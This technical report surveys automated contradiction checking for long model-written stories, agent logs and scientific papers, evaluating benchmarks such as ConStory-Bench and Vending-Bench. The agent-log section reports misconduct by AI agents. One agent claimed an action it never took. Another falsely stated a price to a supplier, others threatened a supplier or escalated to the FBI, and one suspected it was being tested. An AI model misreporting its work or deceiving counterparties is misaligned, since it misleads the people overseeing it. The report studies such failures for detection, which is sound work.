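Any design that extracts facts and then compares them needs to deal with lost context and false alarms. The record fields for time, speaker and scope restore the context, and comparing only records with the same entity and property leaves fewer pairs that could raise a false alarm. For example, 40 records form 780 pairs, but only 60 if they are compared within ten groups of four.

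A system that compares more pairs needs a lower error rate per pair, whichever model it uses. But the failure isn't evidence against comparing records that include their context, or against using a current language model to compare them.

### ConStory-Checker

Li and colleagues built ConStory-Checker to count errors in model-written stories of up to about 10,000 words. They describe four stages:

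1. Prompts for five categories (time and plot, characters, the story's world, factual details, and style) extract passages likely to contain contradictions.
2. The system compares these passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
3. For every contradiction, it records the reasoning, the quotes with their positions, and the type of error.
4. It puts the results into a standard report in JSON, a format that other programs can read.

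OpenAI's o4-mini makes the judgements, and no code subtracts dates or adds up totals, so the structured report at the end is not the result of a mechanical check. The quotes make each flag easy to review, but they don't make the comparison more reliable.

The published prompts suggest that even the first two stages aren't really separate. Under the time prompt, the model has to return sentences with "conflicting calendar information" and the statement each one conflicts with, so it must find a contradiction before it can extract anything. This leaves no neutral list of dates to check afterwards. Wan and Chen describe the procedure similarly, with the judge receiving the story and one category at a time and returning contradictions with quotes.

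Li and colleagues give five examples of errors the checker found. The clearest is a character whose blue eyes later turn emerald. At least two others look doubtful. In one, a narrator has been hitchhiking since a decade before the millennium, and later answers "about six years". The checker treated this as ten years against six, but someone who started around 1990 would have been hitchhiking for six years in 1996. In the other, a narrator lives beneath a ruined opera house, and later describes a night when the building was full of life, which could be a memory. The quoted passages don't contradict each other in either case, though the complete stories might settle both.

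### The validation on planted errors

To test the checker, Li and colleagues had a large Qwen model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors, 200 in each category. Two professional writers of web novels looked for the same errors:

| Category | Flags | Correct flags | Precision | Recall | Writers' average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 126 | 121 | 0.960 | 0.605 | 0.242 |
| Factual details | 148 | 125 | 0.845 | 0.625 | 0.068 |
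| Style | 76 | 70 | 0.921 | 0.350 | 0.090 |
| Time | 147 | 120 | 0.816 | 0.600 | 0.203 |
| The story's world | 125 | 114 | 0.912 | 0.570 | 0.090 |
| All | 622 | 550 | 0.884 | 0.550 | 0.139 |

The checker missed 450 of the 1,000 errors, including 80 of the 200 errors of time, the category where its precision was lowest. A method that calculates with dates might do better on errors of time, but the results don't show how many of the 80 involved anything that code could calculate.

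The March 2026 preprint gives two different results for its human experts. The text reports 171 correct detections and an F1 score of 0.281, while the table reports 138.5 and 0.229. The table averages the results of two people, who must have made 277 correct detections in total, so if one made 171, the other made 106.

The figure of 171 could instead be the number of errors that at least one of the two writers found, but the number of false alarms doesn't match that reading. An F1 score of 0.281 with 171 correct detections implies about 46 false alarms. The two writers raised 143 in total, so even if they shared as many as possible, there were at least 72 different ones. The text therefore most likely describes the better of the two writers, in which case the numbers are compatible.

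Neither version is a fair measure of what people can do. The writers earned $1.00 per story and finished all 200 within two days. If they worked twelve hours a day, they had about seven minutes per story to read it, find the errors, copy both quotes, classify each error and write an explanation. The result shows that the checker finds more errors than hurried readers do, which is a much weaker claim than beating experts.

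Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. A model that has to insert a contradiction will probably state both sides clearly, whereas a natural error may depend on something the story only implies. The planted errors followed the same five categories as the checker's prompts, so the checker was looking for exactly the kinds of error the stories contained. FlawedFictions has a similar bias, because its filter keeps only errors that GPT-4o can recognise when shown the changed lines.

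#### Precision in stories with few errors

The checker's precision of 0.884, or about one wrong flag in nine, applies only to stories with five planted errors each. In those stories, it raised 72 flags that matched no planted error, or 0.36 per story. In stories by Claude Sonnet 4.5, it reported an average of 0.37 errors per story. If false alarms were equally common there, almost all of those reported errors would be false.

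Some of the 72 unmatched flags may have been real errors that the Qwen model made by accident, or side effects of the planted ones. But real errors can't be common in all stories, because GPT-5's stories had only 0.09 reported errors each. Precision falls when real errors are rare, and nobody has published the precision for natural stories. The simplest way to measure it would be to have careful readers check a few hundred flags.

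### Scores for story-writing models

The main scores from ConStory-Bench belong to models from 2025 and earlier:

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length in words | Reported errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 4,949 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.541 | 3,724 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
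| MiniMax-M1-80k | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o had the same number of reported errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. Dividing by length only partly corrects for this, because a consistent 1,200-word story isn't evidence that a model can keep 9,000 words consistent. According to *ConWriter*, which uses the same checker, a model can look more consistent than it is if its stories are much shorter than the prompt requested.

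ConStory-Bench therefore has a second measure, which ranks the models' stories for each prompt by this quantity and then averages the ranks:

Q = words / (1 + errors)

An 8,000-word story with no errors scores 8,000 and an 800-word story with no errors scores 800, although both have an error density of zero. One error halves the score, so a 9,000-word story with a single wrong eye colour scores 4,500 and, oddly, ranks below a 5,000-word story with no errors.

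Missed errors lower every score in the table. If the checker also misses 45% of natural errors, and all its flags are correct, the true density would be about 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.21 for GPT-5. The ranking would stay the same only if the checker missed the same share for every model. A stronger model may make subtler errors, in which case the checker would miss more of them and exaggerate that model's lead.

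The counting method lowers the scores further. According to Wan and Chen, the released code counts how many of the 19 error types occur at least once in a story, so a story with three wrong ages would count the same as a story with one. When GPT-5.6 Luna wrote stories of about 10,000 words without any memory system, this method gave 5.4 errors per 10,000 words, while counting every reported contradiction gave 8.0.

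The newer GPT-5.6 Luna's score can't be compared with GPT-5's 0.113 because Wan and Chen changed the judge's instructions. Their judge reported 6.2 errors per 10,000 words for DeepSeek-V4-Flash writing without a memory system, even when they counted only error types. That is more than eleven times the 0.541 that o4-mini found for the older DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The models and story lengths also differed, but a newer model is unlikely to be that much worse, so most of the gap probably comes from the change in judging. *MUSE* (2026), which describes another story-writing system, uses a third variant of the test, with 38 of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

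The ConWriter tests are more comparable to the 2025 scores because they used ConStory-Checker with o4-mini as the judge, but they compare writing systems rather than the best current models. There is no good evidence yet on whether the best current models contradict themselves less than GPT-5 did.

### Twists, lies and harmless slips

Authors sometimes contradict themselves on purpose. A narrator may lie, or a character who died in chapter 3 may turn up in chapter 20 because the death was staged. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, ConStory-Checker doesn't distinguish such twists from mistakes. Its scores may therefore be worst for stories that depend most on surprise.

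*When Stories Evolve* (2026), which tests storytelling in simulated worlds, uses a stricter rule. It counts a contradiction as an error only if an earlier passage stated the fact or made it unavoidable, and the current passage neither states nor clearly implies a change that reconciles the two. This avoids false alarms about ordinary changes, such as a journey between two scenes. But it would still count the return in chapter 20 as an error if the explanation came only in chapter 21. A checker with the finished story can look ahead for an explanation, which is one advantage over a system that checks each scene during writing.

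A model that finds an explanation for an apparent contradiction may still not accept it. Ahuja and colleagues made another version of FlawedFictions, in which GPT-4o added text to the altered stories to explain the contradictions. These stories replaced the unaltered originals as the error-free half of the test, and both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse. The models may have failed to connect the explanations with the apparent errors. Nobody had checked the explanations, so some of them may also have been inadequate.

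Other contradictions are accidental but do little harm. Watson's war wound is in his shoulder in *A Study in Scarlet* and in his leg in *The Sign of Four*. Strictly speaking, no possible world matches both books, but readers follow the plot without difficulty. Lewis suggested deciding what is true in such a story by looking at consistent versions that stay close to the original. This also suggests a way to judge errors. An error is minor if someone can correct one sentence and leave everything else as it is, as with the wound, and more serious if half the plot depends on both statements.

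Contradictions by an unreliable narrator call for a different response. Suppose the narrator of a detective story claims in chapter 1 that he spent the night of 3 May at home, and admits in chapter 20 that he was at the victim's house. A checker should flag the conflict, but the second statement is a correction. If the record for chapter 20 includes the word "admits", the flag can show it beside the two quotes, and a reviewer can dismiss the conflict in seconds. When a model has forgotten where the narrator was, the text usually contains no such word.

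## Checking the logs of long-running agents

An agent is a program that lets a language model work on a task by calling tools, such as a search engine, an email account or a payment system. A run can take thousands of steps, and the log records each one. Most of the log is already structured, so code can read it directly, without the extraction step that prose needs. A typical entry has a timestamp, the name of a tool, the values the agent passed to it and the value it returned.

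The prose in an agent's logs still needs extraction. Agents write notes, plans and summaries, and some of their tool calls contain prose too. If an agent orders goods by email, for example, the time and recipient are in structured fields, but the products and quantities are in the body of the message.

The model writes the notes and the calls, but the returned values come from other software. If a note gives the stock as 43 and the stock system returned 3 a minute earlier, the note is almost certainly wrong. When a report contradicts itself, it is rarely this clear which statement to correct.

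### One table for calls and notes

The checker needs notes and calls in one event table to compare them. Each row should have the time of the entry, the time of the event it describes, its source, the item, the quantity, the amount of money, and any order or task number. The two times can differ, for example when a note written on Friday describes something that happened on Tuesday. Order numbers make it much easier to link entries about the same order than it is in prose, but the checker still has to match a note about "the mugs I ordered" to the right order.

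Here is an invented log from an agent that runs a small shop. Code calculated the last two columns from the tool results alone, ignoring the notes:

| Line | Time | Source | Entry | Stock | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 June, 09:00 | tool result | 12 mugs in stock, €400 in cash | 12 | €400 |
| 2 | 2 June, 09:05 | call and result | order 40 mugs; €120 paid, delivery expected 5 June | 12 | €280 |
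| 3 | 4 June, 18:00 | tool result | 9 mugs sold for €72 | 3 | €352 |
| 4 | 5 June, 08:00 | note | "The 40 mugs I ordered on 3 June have arrived." | 3 | €352 |
| 5 | 5 June, 08:05 | call and result | ship 30 mugs to a school; dispatch recorded, €240 received | −27 | €592 |
| 6 | 5 June, 08:10 | note | "Cash is now €612." | −27 | €592 |
| 7 | 5 June, 15:20 | tool result | 40 mugs delivered | 13 | €592 |
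| 8 | 5 June, 18:00 | tool result | 13 mugs in stock, €592 in cash | 13 | €592 |

The check that fires is a running total that must never be negative:

opening stock + deliveries so far − mugs sold or shipped so far ≥ 0

At line 5 this gives 12 + 0 − 39 = −27. The delivery that would have covered the shipment came 7 hours and 15 minutes later. By the evening the stock is 12 + 40 − 39 = 13, which matches line 8, so a checker that compared only the opening and closing stock would find nothing wrong.

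The mistake began when the agent treated the expected date in line 2 as an arrival. If the code had likewise added the note's 40 mugs to the stock, it would have calculated a stock of 43 at 08:00 and not flagged the shipment. It would then have expected 53 mugs in the evening and wrongly flagged line 8. The code should therefore compare notes with the calculated stock but never use them to change it.

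A reviewer still has to look at the flag. Perhaps the boxes came at 07:30 and nobody entered them in the system until 15:20, in which case the note was right.

### Checks for logs

Three of the checks below fail in the shop's log. The other two examples come from an invented agent that converts files.

| Check | What the code tests | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Use before delivery | stock never falls below zero | 30 mugs leave when 3 are in stock |
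| Running balance | the last balance plus all entries since then equals the new one | €352 plus €240 becomes €612 |
| Completed tasks | the count rises by the number of tasks completed since the last count | 14 files done, then 17, with one conversion in between |
| Date of an earlier step | the date in a note matches the timestamp of that step | the note dates the order to 3 June, but the call was on 2 June |
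| Reported action | each action in a note has a matching call | "I have sent the client the files", but no email went out |

The balance and task checks need a complete log. If the log omits a €20 refund, the balance of €612 could be correct. The last two checks depend on correct linking and on distinguishing plans from completed actions.

Some rules concern the order of calls. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, show how to write them in a form that code can test. In their example, a customer service agent has to identify a customer before it looks up an order. The rule names both tools and puts conditions on the result of the earlier call. Leaving out a condition that the order exists, it looks like this in logic:

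∀t ∀o: get_order_details(o) at t ⟹ ∃s < t: find_user_id_by_email at s returned u, where u ≠ "user not found" and u = owner(o)

In words, whenever the agent looks up an order o, an earlier call must have identified a user, and that user must own the order. The ownership condition prevents the agent from identifying one customer and opening another's order. Checking it may require information that neither call contains, so Kamath and colleagues record the state of the tools along with the inputs and outputs. Someone with only a list of calls can check their sequence but perhaps not who owned each order.

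A rule that only requires a delivery before each shipment would be too weak to check the mug stock. If a shop received ten mugs in May, every shipment in June would pass, however many mugs it shipped, so the stock check has to add up quantities.

An action that breaks an ordering rule may be unwise rather than contradictory. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before it had an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. The log of that payment can be consistent, because it is possible to pay too early. A log that shows 30 mugs shipped from a stock of 3 is contradictory, because that is impossible. The report on a log should flag unwise actions separately from impossible ones.

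### Misread deliveries in Vending-Bench

The mistake with the mugs is modelled on a real one. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine business. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered goods by email and had a second agent stock the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

Every model had runs that went wrong, usually in the same way. The supplier's confirmation gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that day, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told a second agent to stock the machine. But deliveries could arrive later in the day, so the second agent reported an error. Waiting a few hours or checking the inventory again would have solved the problem.

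Many agents built on a wrong assumption about deliveries for hundreds of steps, an extreme case of an early error leading to later ones. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory only once, before the goods came, and later threatened the supplier with legal action. In its worst run, OpenAI's o3-mini made the same delivery mistake and later wrote that it was moving on to the next day, but didn't call the tool to do so. It made no working tool call for about 1,300 messages. The check for reported actions would have caught this almost immediately.

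Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that the business had failed. Over 800 messages later, it recovered from the mistake when it found that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock. It then had the machine stocked and made some sales. A program could have compared the two times as soon as the email arrived.

#### Was a full context window to blame?

The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time. In most of these tests, the agent received only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, plus whatever it looked up in its notes. Across nine models, Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.167 between the average day the agent's history reached this limit and the average day sales stopped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after reaching the limit. Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input can't be the only reason for the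 failures.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. The correlation is low because of one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling 86 days before its memory was full. Without that model, the published figures give a correlation of 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and minimum results are also identical, so its figures may come from a single run.

A high correlation wouldn't prove the opposite, though, because runs ended after 2,000 messages. A model that used many messages per day would fill its memory early and also have fewer days to sell anything.

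In a more informative test with GPT-4o mini, agents with a larger memory did worse. This is hard to explain if the main problem was forgetting old entries, but it is compatible with longer input making the model less reliable. The delivery mistake can happen without either problem, because a model can confuse an expected date with an arrival while the confirmation email is still in its input.

### Results from late 2026

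The models in that study are now old. Andon Labs has since replaced the test with a harder version that lasts a simulated year, in which deliveries can be late and suppliers can cheat or go bankrupt. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the top-ranked models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year, with no sign of getting worse. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515.

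Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428. Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times what the best model earned.

In the newest result, from November, Claude Fable 5.2 finished twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), which relays a post by Andon Labs. The model recognised the test, remembered details from the paper about it and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trick. An agent that distrusts its tools may deliberately write notes that differ from the values they return.

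There doesn't seem to be a published count of how often these models still mistake an expected delivery for a real one. The closest evidence comes from *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which agents ran 20 vending machines from a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days. Ordered goods normally took three days to reach the warehouse. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with 309,000 yuan, but the other four models finished with 92,000 to 148,000, less than the 211,000 earned by a simple rule-based program. These bank balances don't show how often an agent mistook an expected delivery for a real one.

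On day 170 of one run, Kimi K3 tried to send goods to seven sites while an order was still in transit. The simulator rejected all 49 allocations because the warehouse didn't have enough of those products. The agent had seen a warehouse total of 4,701 units, but that total covered all products, so a stock check has to run separately for each product. Kimi K3 then ended the day and waited for the delivery, which the 2025 agents often failed to do.

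GLM-5.3-Flash requested four units of a product for each of four sites when only three units were left in total. After the requests were rejected, it sent the three units to one site. Five days later, it made the same four impossible requests and corrected them in the same way. Requesting too many units isn't necessarily a contradiction, but a search for repeated rejected calls would find this pattern. Shi and colleagues present these episodes as individual cases and don't estimate how common they are.

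#### False statements about earlier steps

Logs also help explain why a model made a false statement. Claude Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 per soda, and 13 steps later told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00. The running record of prices shows the conflict, but it doesn't show whether the model forgot the price or lied. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Here, $1.00 was the discounted price the model had asked for but not received.

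A checker can apply part of this rule by recording what was in the agent's context at each step. Comparing deliveries with payments would also help, because GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. The stock and cash records in such a log can each add up, yet comparing them can reveal a missing payment.

### Logs with known answers

Real logs don't come with a list of their errors. Arya (2026), in *RECON*, describes a way to produce texts whose timelines are known exactly. The texts are criminal, medical and financial case files of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens rather than agent logs, and the benchmark tests whether models can answer questions about them. But the procedure would suit logs well:

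1. Code generates a skeleton of events with timestamps, people, evidence and causes. No event may come before its cause.
2. A language model turns the skeleton into prose. It can choose the wording but must not change times, names or facts.
3. Code compares the timestamps and identifiers in the prose with the skeleton, and the model rewrites any passage that fails.

The validation caught every case in which timestamps were reversed on purpose. This is reassuring about the test data, but it doesn't show that a checker could recover the timeline without the skeleton, because comparing a timestamp with a stored one is easy. The comparison may also miss a phrase like "the next morning" that conflicts with a correct timestamp.

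To make a test log, code could simulate a shop and produce the agent's tool calls and the values they return, and a model could write the agent's notes. Changing one date or amount in a copy of the log would then create an error at a known place.

The skeletons also allowed a test of how much models gain from perfect records. The best accuracy was 22.4% for systems working from the case files and 54.6% for models given the structured records instead, so nearly half the answers were still wrong even with perfect records. For questions that required comparing several parallel records within a time window, the best score rose only from 0.237 to 0.384 (on a scale that subtracts points for some wrong answers).

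### What logs can hide

Timestamps in a log can come from clocks that disagree. Suppose a warehouse clock is four minutes fast and records a delivery at 08:07, while the shop's clock, which is correct, records the shipment at 08:05. The delivery came at 08:03, before the shipment. If two clocks can differ by up to d minutes, the code should treat the order of events as known only when their timestamps are more than d minutes apart. The code can determine some orderings without timestamps, because a tool call always comes before its result.

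Logs from simulations can contain both simulated times and the computer's own timestamps, and mixing the two would produce a timeline full of false conflicts. In the original Vending-Bench, each tool call moves the simulated clock forward by between 5 minutes and 5 hours, and a run covering months of simulated time takes 5 to 10 real hours.

When several agents work in parallel, their log entries interleave. Suppose two agents both read a stock of 40 mugs, and each ships 30. Each log is consistent on its own, but together the agents shipped 20 mugs that don't exist. Merging the logs exposes this error but can also produce false alarms. If one agent reads a cash balance of €352 and writes it down just after the other has spent €100, the note is out of date, but the agent copied the figure correctly. Recording which reading each note relies on lets the code distinguish an out-of-date figure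 from a miscopied one.

Missing logs cause similar trouble. Claude 3.5 Sonnet regularly had the second agent check what was in the machine, but the tool counts that Backlund and Petersson published leave out the second agent's calls, so the model seems to have hardly ever checked. Comparing reported actions with only the main agent's log would therefore raise false alarms.

Long logs are often truncated or summarised. If the deleted part includes the delivery of 40 mugs, every later shipment can look impossible. The code should then start from the next stock reading that a tool returned and mark everything before it as unknown. It shouldn't start from a summary by the agent, which is just another note. If the summary says "43 mugs in stock", that may be the mistake the checker is supposed to find, and the entries that would expose it have been deleted.

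Finally, a consistent log doesn't show that anyone did the work. In the shop's log, "dispatch recorded" means only that a database has a new row, whether or not a parcel left the building. An agent that converts files can mark 20 of 20 as done, with 20 matching calls and a correct count, and still leave 20 empty files, which a checker would discover only by opening them.

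## Mechanical checks compared with a model judge

Nobody seems to have compared extraction and code with a model judge on the same long, model-written texts. The closest test is the November 2026 benchmark of automated reviewers by Zubeldia and colleagues, the source of several planted errors described earlier. It uses scientific papers, which are not known to be model outputs, and the systems it compares differ in more than their use of code. But a system with fixed checks did look for the same numerical errors as models that only read the text.

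### Planted errors in 30 papers

The benchmark has 15 papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, none longer than 20 pages. Each paper has a clean copy and three altered copies, with 357 planted errors in total. An altered copy normally contains four errors: one in a number, one in the mathematics, one in a citation and one "general issue", such as a method that conflicts with the results. Twelve systems reviewed the copies, and a panel of three models decided which errors each review had found. One of the researchers checked 132 of these decisions blind and disagreed with five. In all five, the panel had credited a detection, so the published rates may be slightly too high.

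The table gives the share of number errors that five of the systems found, with astrophysics before the slash and machine learning after it. Claude Code is a program that lets the model read files and run code it writes.

| System | One-sentence prompt | Short prompt (471 words) | Detailed prompt (5,946 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reading only | 80.0% / 80.0% | 88.9% / 95.6% | 79.5% / 91.1% |
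| Claude Opus 4.7, reading only | 55.8% / 55.6% | 86.7% / 79.5% | 79.1% / 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading only | 13.3% / 4.4% | 28.9% / 64.4% | 57.8% / 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 42.2% / 42.2% | 88.9% / 91.1% | 91.1% / 86.7% |
| Skepthical, with fixed checks | – | – | 80.0% / 91.1% |

Skepthical found number errors about as well as GPT-5.5 did when GPT-5.5 read the paper with detailed instructions. GPT-5.5 was half a percentage point behind in astrophysics and level in machine learning. With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 found more number errors than Skepthical in both fields. Each figure is based on only 43 to 45 errors, so one error changes it by more than two percentage points.

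Detailed instructions alone raised Claude Opus 4.7's score in astrophysics from 55.8% to 79.1%. A study that compared code with a judge given only one sentence of instructions could therefore credit the code with a gain that a better prompt would also have produced.

#### How much of this was code?

Skepthical found 36 of the 45 number errors planted in astrophysics (80.0%), but only 27 of those (60% of the planted errors) came from its numerics section. Extraction and fixed checks alone therefore apparently fell well short of GPT-5.5.

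The best evidence that code helps comes from Claude Code. With the same model and the same detailed prompt, adding tools raised the share of number errors found in astrophysics from 79.1% to 91.1%. But the tools also let the model work in several steps instead of one, which may explain part of the gain. The gain was only about two points with the short prompt, and about the same in machine learning with the detailed prompt.

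Claude Code also ran surprisingly little code. With detailed instructions, it wrote 21 multi-line scripts while reviewing the 60 astrophysics copies. Each altered copy has one number error, so at least 20 of its 41 detections came from copies where it ran no such script, though one-line calculations may have helped. With the one-sentence prompt, it wrote no scripts and did worse than the same model without tools, so giving a model access to code is evidently not enough to make it use code for checking.

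#### Severity and false alarms

The number errors were subtle (such as a changed second decimal in a figure in the abstract), clear (such as two swapped digits) or blatant (such as percentages that add up to 115). Averaged over the systems that worked at all, detection rose with severity from 53.6% to 58.7% to 72.0% in astrophysics, and from 57.0% to 69.6% to 71.1% in machine learning. GPT-5.5 with the one-sentence prompt found every blatant error but fewer than half of the subtle ones. Code should have an advantage with subtle errors because it compares 0.34 with 0.35 as reliably as 14 with 140, as long as both values are in the records.

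On the clean copies, the panel and its automatic checks judged 3 of Skepthical's 106 flags to be false in astrophysics, and 4 of 99 in machine learning. GPT-5.5's false-flag rates rose from 3.4% with the detailed prompt to 17.1% with the short one in astrophysics, and from 13.0% to 21.4% in machine learning, so its high detection rates with the short prompt came with more false flags. In astrophysics, this increase may matter less to someone who only wants numbers checked, because most of the additional false flags were about mathematics. Across the stronger systems, 30% of the flags about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of the flags about general issues in astrophysics.

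Skepthical's low false-alarm rates warrant some caution because Zubeldia and colleagues used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide whether flags about mathematics were false. If the module made the same mistake twice, a false alarm would have counted as correct.

### Case by case

Neither method scores better overall, so the choice depends on the kind of contradiction and on what happens to the flags. The table separates measured results from inferences.

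| Task | Likely to do better | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Long sums | code | inferred: judges did badly, but nobody ran code on the same documents |
| Chains of several statements | code | measured for a model with scripts, inferred for fixed checks |
| Repeatability | code | certain for the arithmetic, not measured for whole systems |
| Evidence a reviewer can verify | code | measured weakness of a judge, inferred advantage of code |
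| Noticing which statements to check | judge | measured in one system |
| Conflicts outside the schema | judge | partly measured |
| Motives, implied facts and irony | judge | inferred |

#### Long sums

He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, tested how well models find errors in financial documents. Their benchmark, published in August, has 973 Chinese documents with 4,123 planted errors of 15 types. The model reads a document and has to quote each wrong sentence and name the type of error. GPT-4o had the best overall score, but its results for three types of internal contradiction were very uneven:

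| Type of error | Example | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time contradiction | bids open on 22 May, but the deadline for submitting them is 23 May | 80.0% | 38.9% |
| Inconsistent figures | a tax rate is 6% in one place and 8% in another | 60.0% | 9.5% |
| Wrong calculation | sales of three kinds of hip joint don't add up to the total | 22.2% | 6.3% |

GPT-4o missed most of the wrong calculations, and about 15 of every 16 calculation errors it reported were not among the planted errors. The scoring is strict, because it counts a correct quote with the wrong error type as both a miss and a false alarm. Even so, we would expect this ranking from a model that answers without working through the calculations.

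These results are old, since He and colleagues ran the tests in May 2025. The 22.2% figure may also rest on very few cases. The recall figures for the Qwen models are consistent with a total of 167 calculation errors, but no whole number out of 167 gives 22.22%. The team therefore probably scored GPT-4o on a smaller sample, perhaps with only 9 or 18 calculation errors. On a small English version of the benchmark, the newer GPT-5 had 50% recall and 57% precision across all error types. Two finance students who read 100 of the documents found only 44% of the errors in the category that includes these three types, though 85% of their flags were correct.

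Nobody tried extraction and code on these documents. But once the three hip joint figures and the total are in a table, code can check the sum without arithmetic mistakes. He et al. used the same idea when they built the benchmark. To filter the planted calculation errors, they had GPT-4o write out the formulas instead of judging directly whether an error was suitable.

Multiplication also reveals a mismatch in their paper. The annotator instructions, in an appendix, limit each document to four errors. The 973 documents could therefore contain at most 4 × 973 = 3,892 errors, but the introduction gives the total as 4,123. Perhaps the annotators treated the limit as a target and sometimes exceeded it.

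#### Chains of several statements

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, gave models contradictory statements about the relative positions of invented places on a map. Each question let the model either give the position of one place relative to another or answer that the information was inconsistent. GPT-4o reported the inconsistency in 15% of 380 questions, DeepSeek-R1 in 58%, o1-mini in 91% and o4-mini in 99%.

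The contradiction resembles the impossible trial described earlier, but involves places instead of dates. Each step could be true on its own, but they can't all be true. Code can check a chain of twenty such steps almost as easily as a chain of four.

The result for o4-mini suggests that models that reason before answering can do this too, at least when they are given all the statements and told that these may conflict. It is weaker evidence than 380 questions would normally provide. Twenty places form exactly 380 ordered pairs, so Lin and colleagues may have asked about every pair on a single impossible map. The test also had no consistent maps, so o4-mini's 99% does not measure how well it avoids false alarms.

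In a long report, the judge also has to find the statements before it can compare them. The memo packets described at the start of this report test both skills, and GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on them when it could use files and scripts through mini-swe-agent. This is the strongest measured evidence for organising the statements before comparing them, but it isn't evidence for a fixed extraction schema, because the model chose how to organise them.

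#### Repeatability

A mechanical check always gives the same result when the same code runs on the same records. If someone corrects the handover date in the archive report, rerunning the date check on the corrected record shows whether that conflict is gone. If a model judge reads the corrected report and doesn't mention the handover, it may have compared the dates and found no conflict, or it may have overlooked them this time.

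A mechanical check gives the same result each time it runs on the same records, but the extraction that produces those records can vary from run to run. To keep its results consistent, a checker has to save the records and extract again only from passages that have changed. Zubeldia and colleagues scored one review of each copy by each system, so their results don't show how much either kind of system varies between runs.

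#### Evidence a reviewer can verify

A flag is of little use if it points to the wrong sentences. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, measured this on ContraDoc, a set of 449 documents with one contradictory sentence each and 442 consistent ones. The documents average about 38 sentences. (About half of them are contradictory, so FactTrack's precision of 53% on ContraDoc, mentioned earlier, is little better than flagging at random if its developers used the whole set.)

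When asked directly, GPT-4o flagged 76.3% of the contradictory documents, but also 39.9% of the consistent ones. It quoted the planted sentence in only 53.6% of the contradictory documents. A reviewer who checked the quotes would therefore not have found the planted sentence in about three of every ten correctly flagged documents. Asking GPT-4o to review its own answer lowered the false alarm rate to 14.4%, but it then flagged only 67.0% of the contradictory documents and quoted the planted sentence in 49.0%.

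GPT-4o did far worse when a document contained two contradictions. Tan and colleagues made such documents by joining pairs of documents that each contained one, and asked GPT-4o about each joined document several times. Combining its answers by majority vote flagged 87.8% of the joined documents, but the combined quotes included 39.3% of the planted sentences, and included both in only 4.6% of the documents. If finding one sentence had no effect on finding the other, we would expect both in about 15% of the documents (0.393² ≈ 0.15). The model may well stop searching after it finds one contradiction.

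Every flag from a mechanical check lists the records involved, and the check can continue after the first failure. The evidence may still be wrong, because a record can misrepresent its source span, but a reviewer can compare the quote with the calculation to work out which is wrong.

#### What a judge notices

A model judge doesn't depend on an earlier selection of statements. That dependence was the weak point of Skepthical's numerics section. The mathematics section did even worse, identifying only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors that the whole review found in astrophysics. Models that read the complete paper with a general checklist found most of the others.

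ContraDoc has eight types of contradiction, and code could readily test only some of them. Conflicting numbers and incompatible family relations fit into a table. Other documents contain a rescue team that searches for a missing boy first "worriedly" and then "happily", or a door that someone slams and that opens as a result. A developer could add fields for moods and for what doors do, but would have to think of them before seeing the document. Tan and colleagues don't break down their results by type, so the judge's advantage here is an inference. (One of the types also covers conflicts with outside knowledge, which are not internal contradictions.)

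Motives are harder still. Suppose Daniel Osei spends three chapters trying to stop the digitisation project, then works through the night to save it. The story needs a reason for the change, but no two facts about him conflict the way two birthplaces would. Only someone who has followed the story can tell whether the reason is missing.

Mechanical checks also have trouble with contradictions that depend on implied facts. For example, page 12 might say that the power was off all day on 13 March, while page 20 says that the team scanned 400 pages that day. These statements conflict only because scanners need electricity. A model judge can apply that background knowledge without being given a rule, but code needs one, and writing a rule for every appliance would be impractical.

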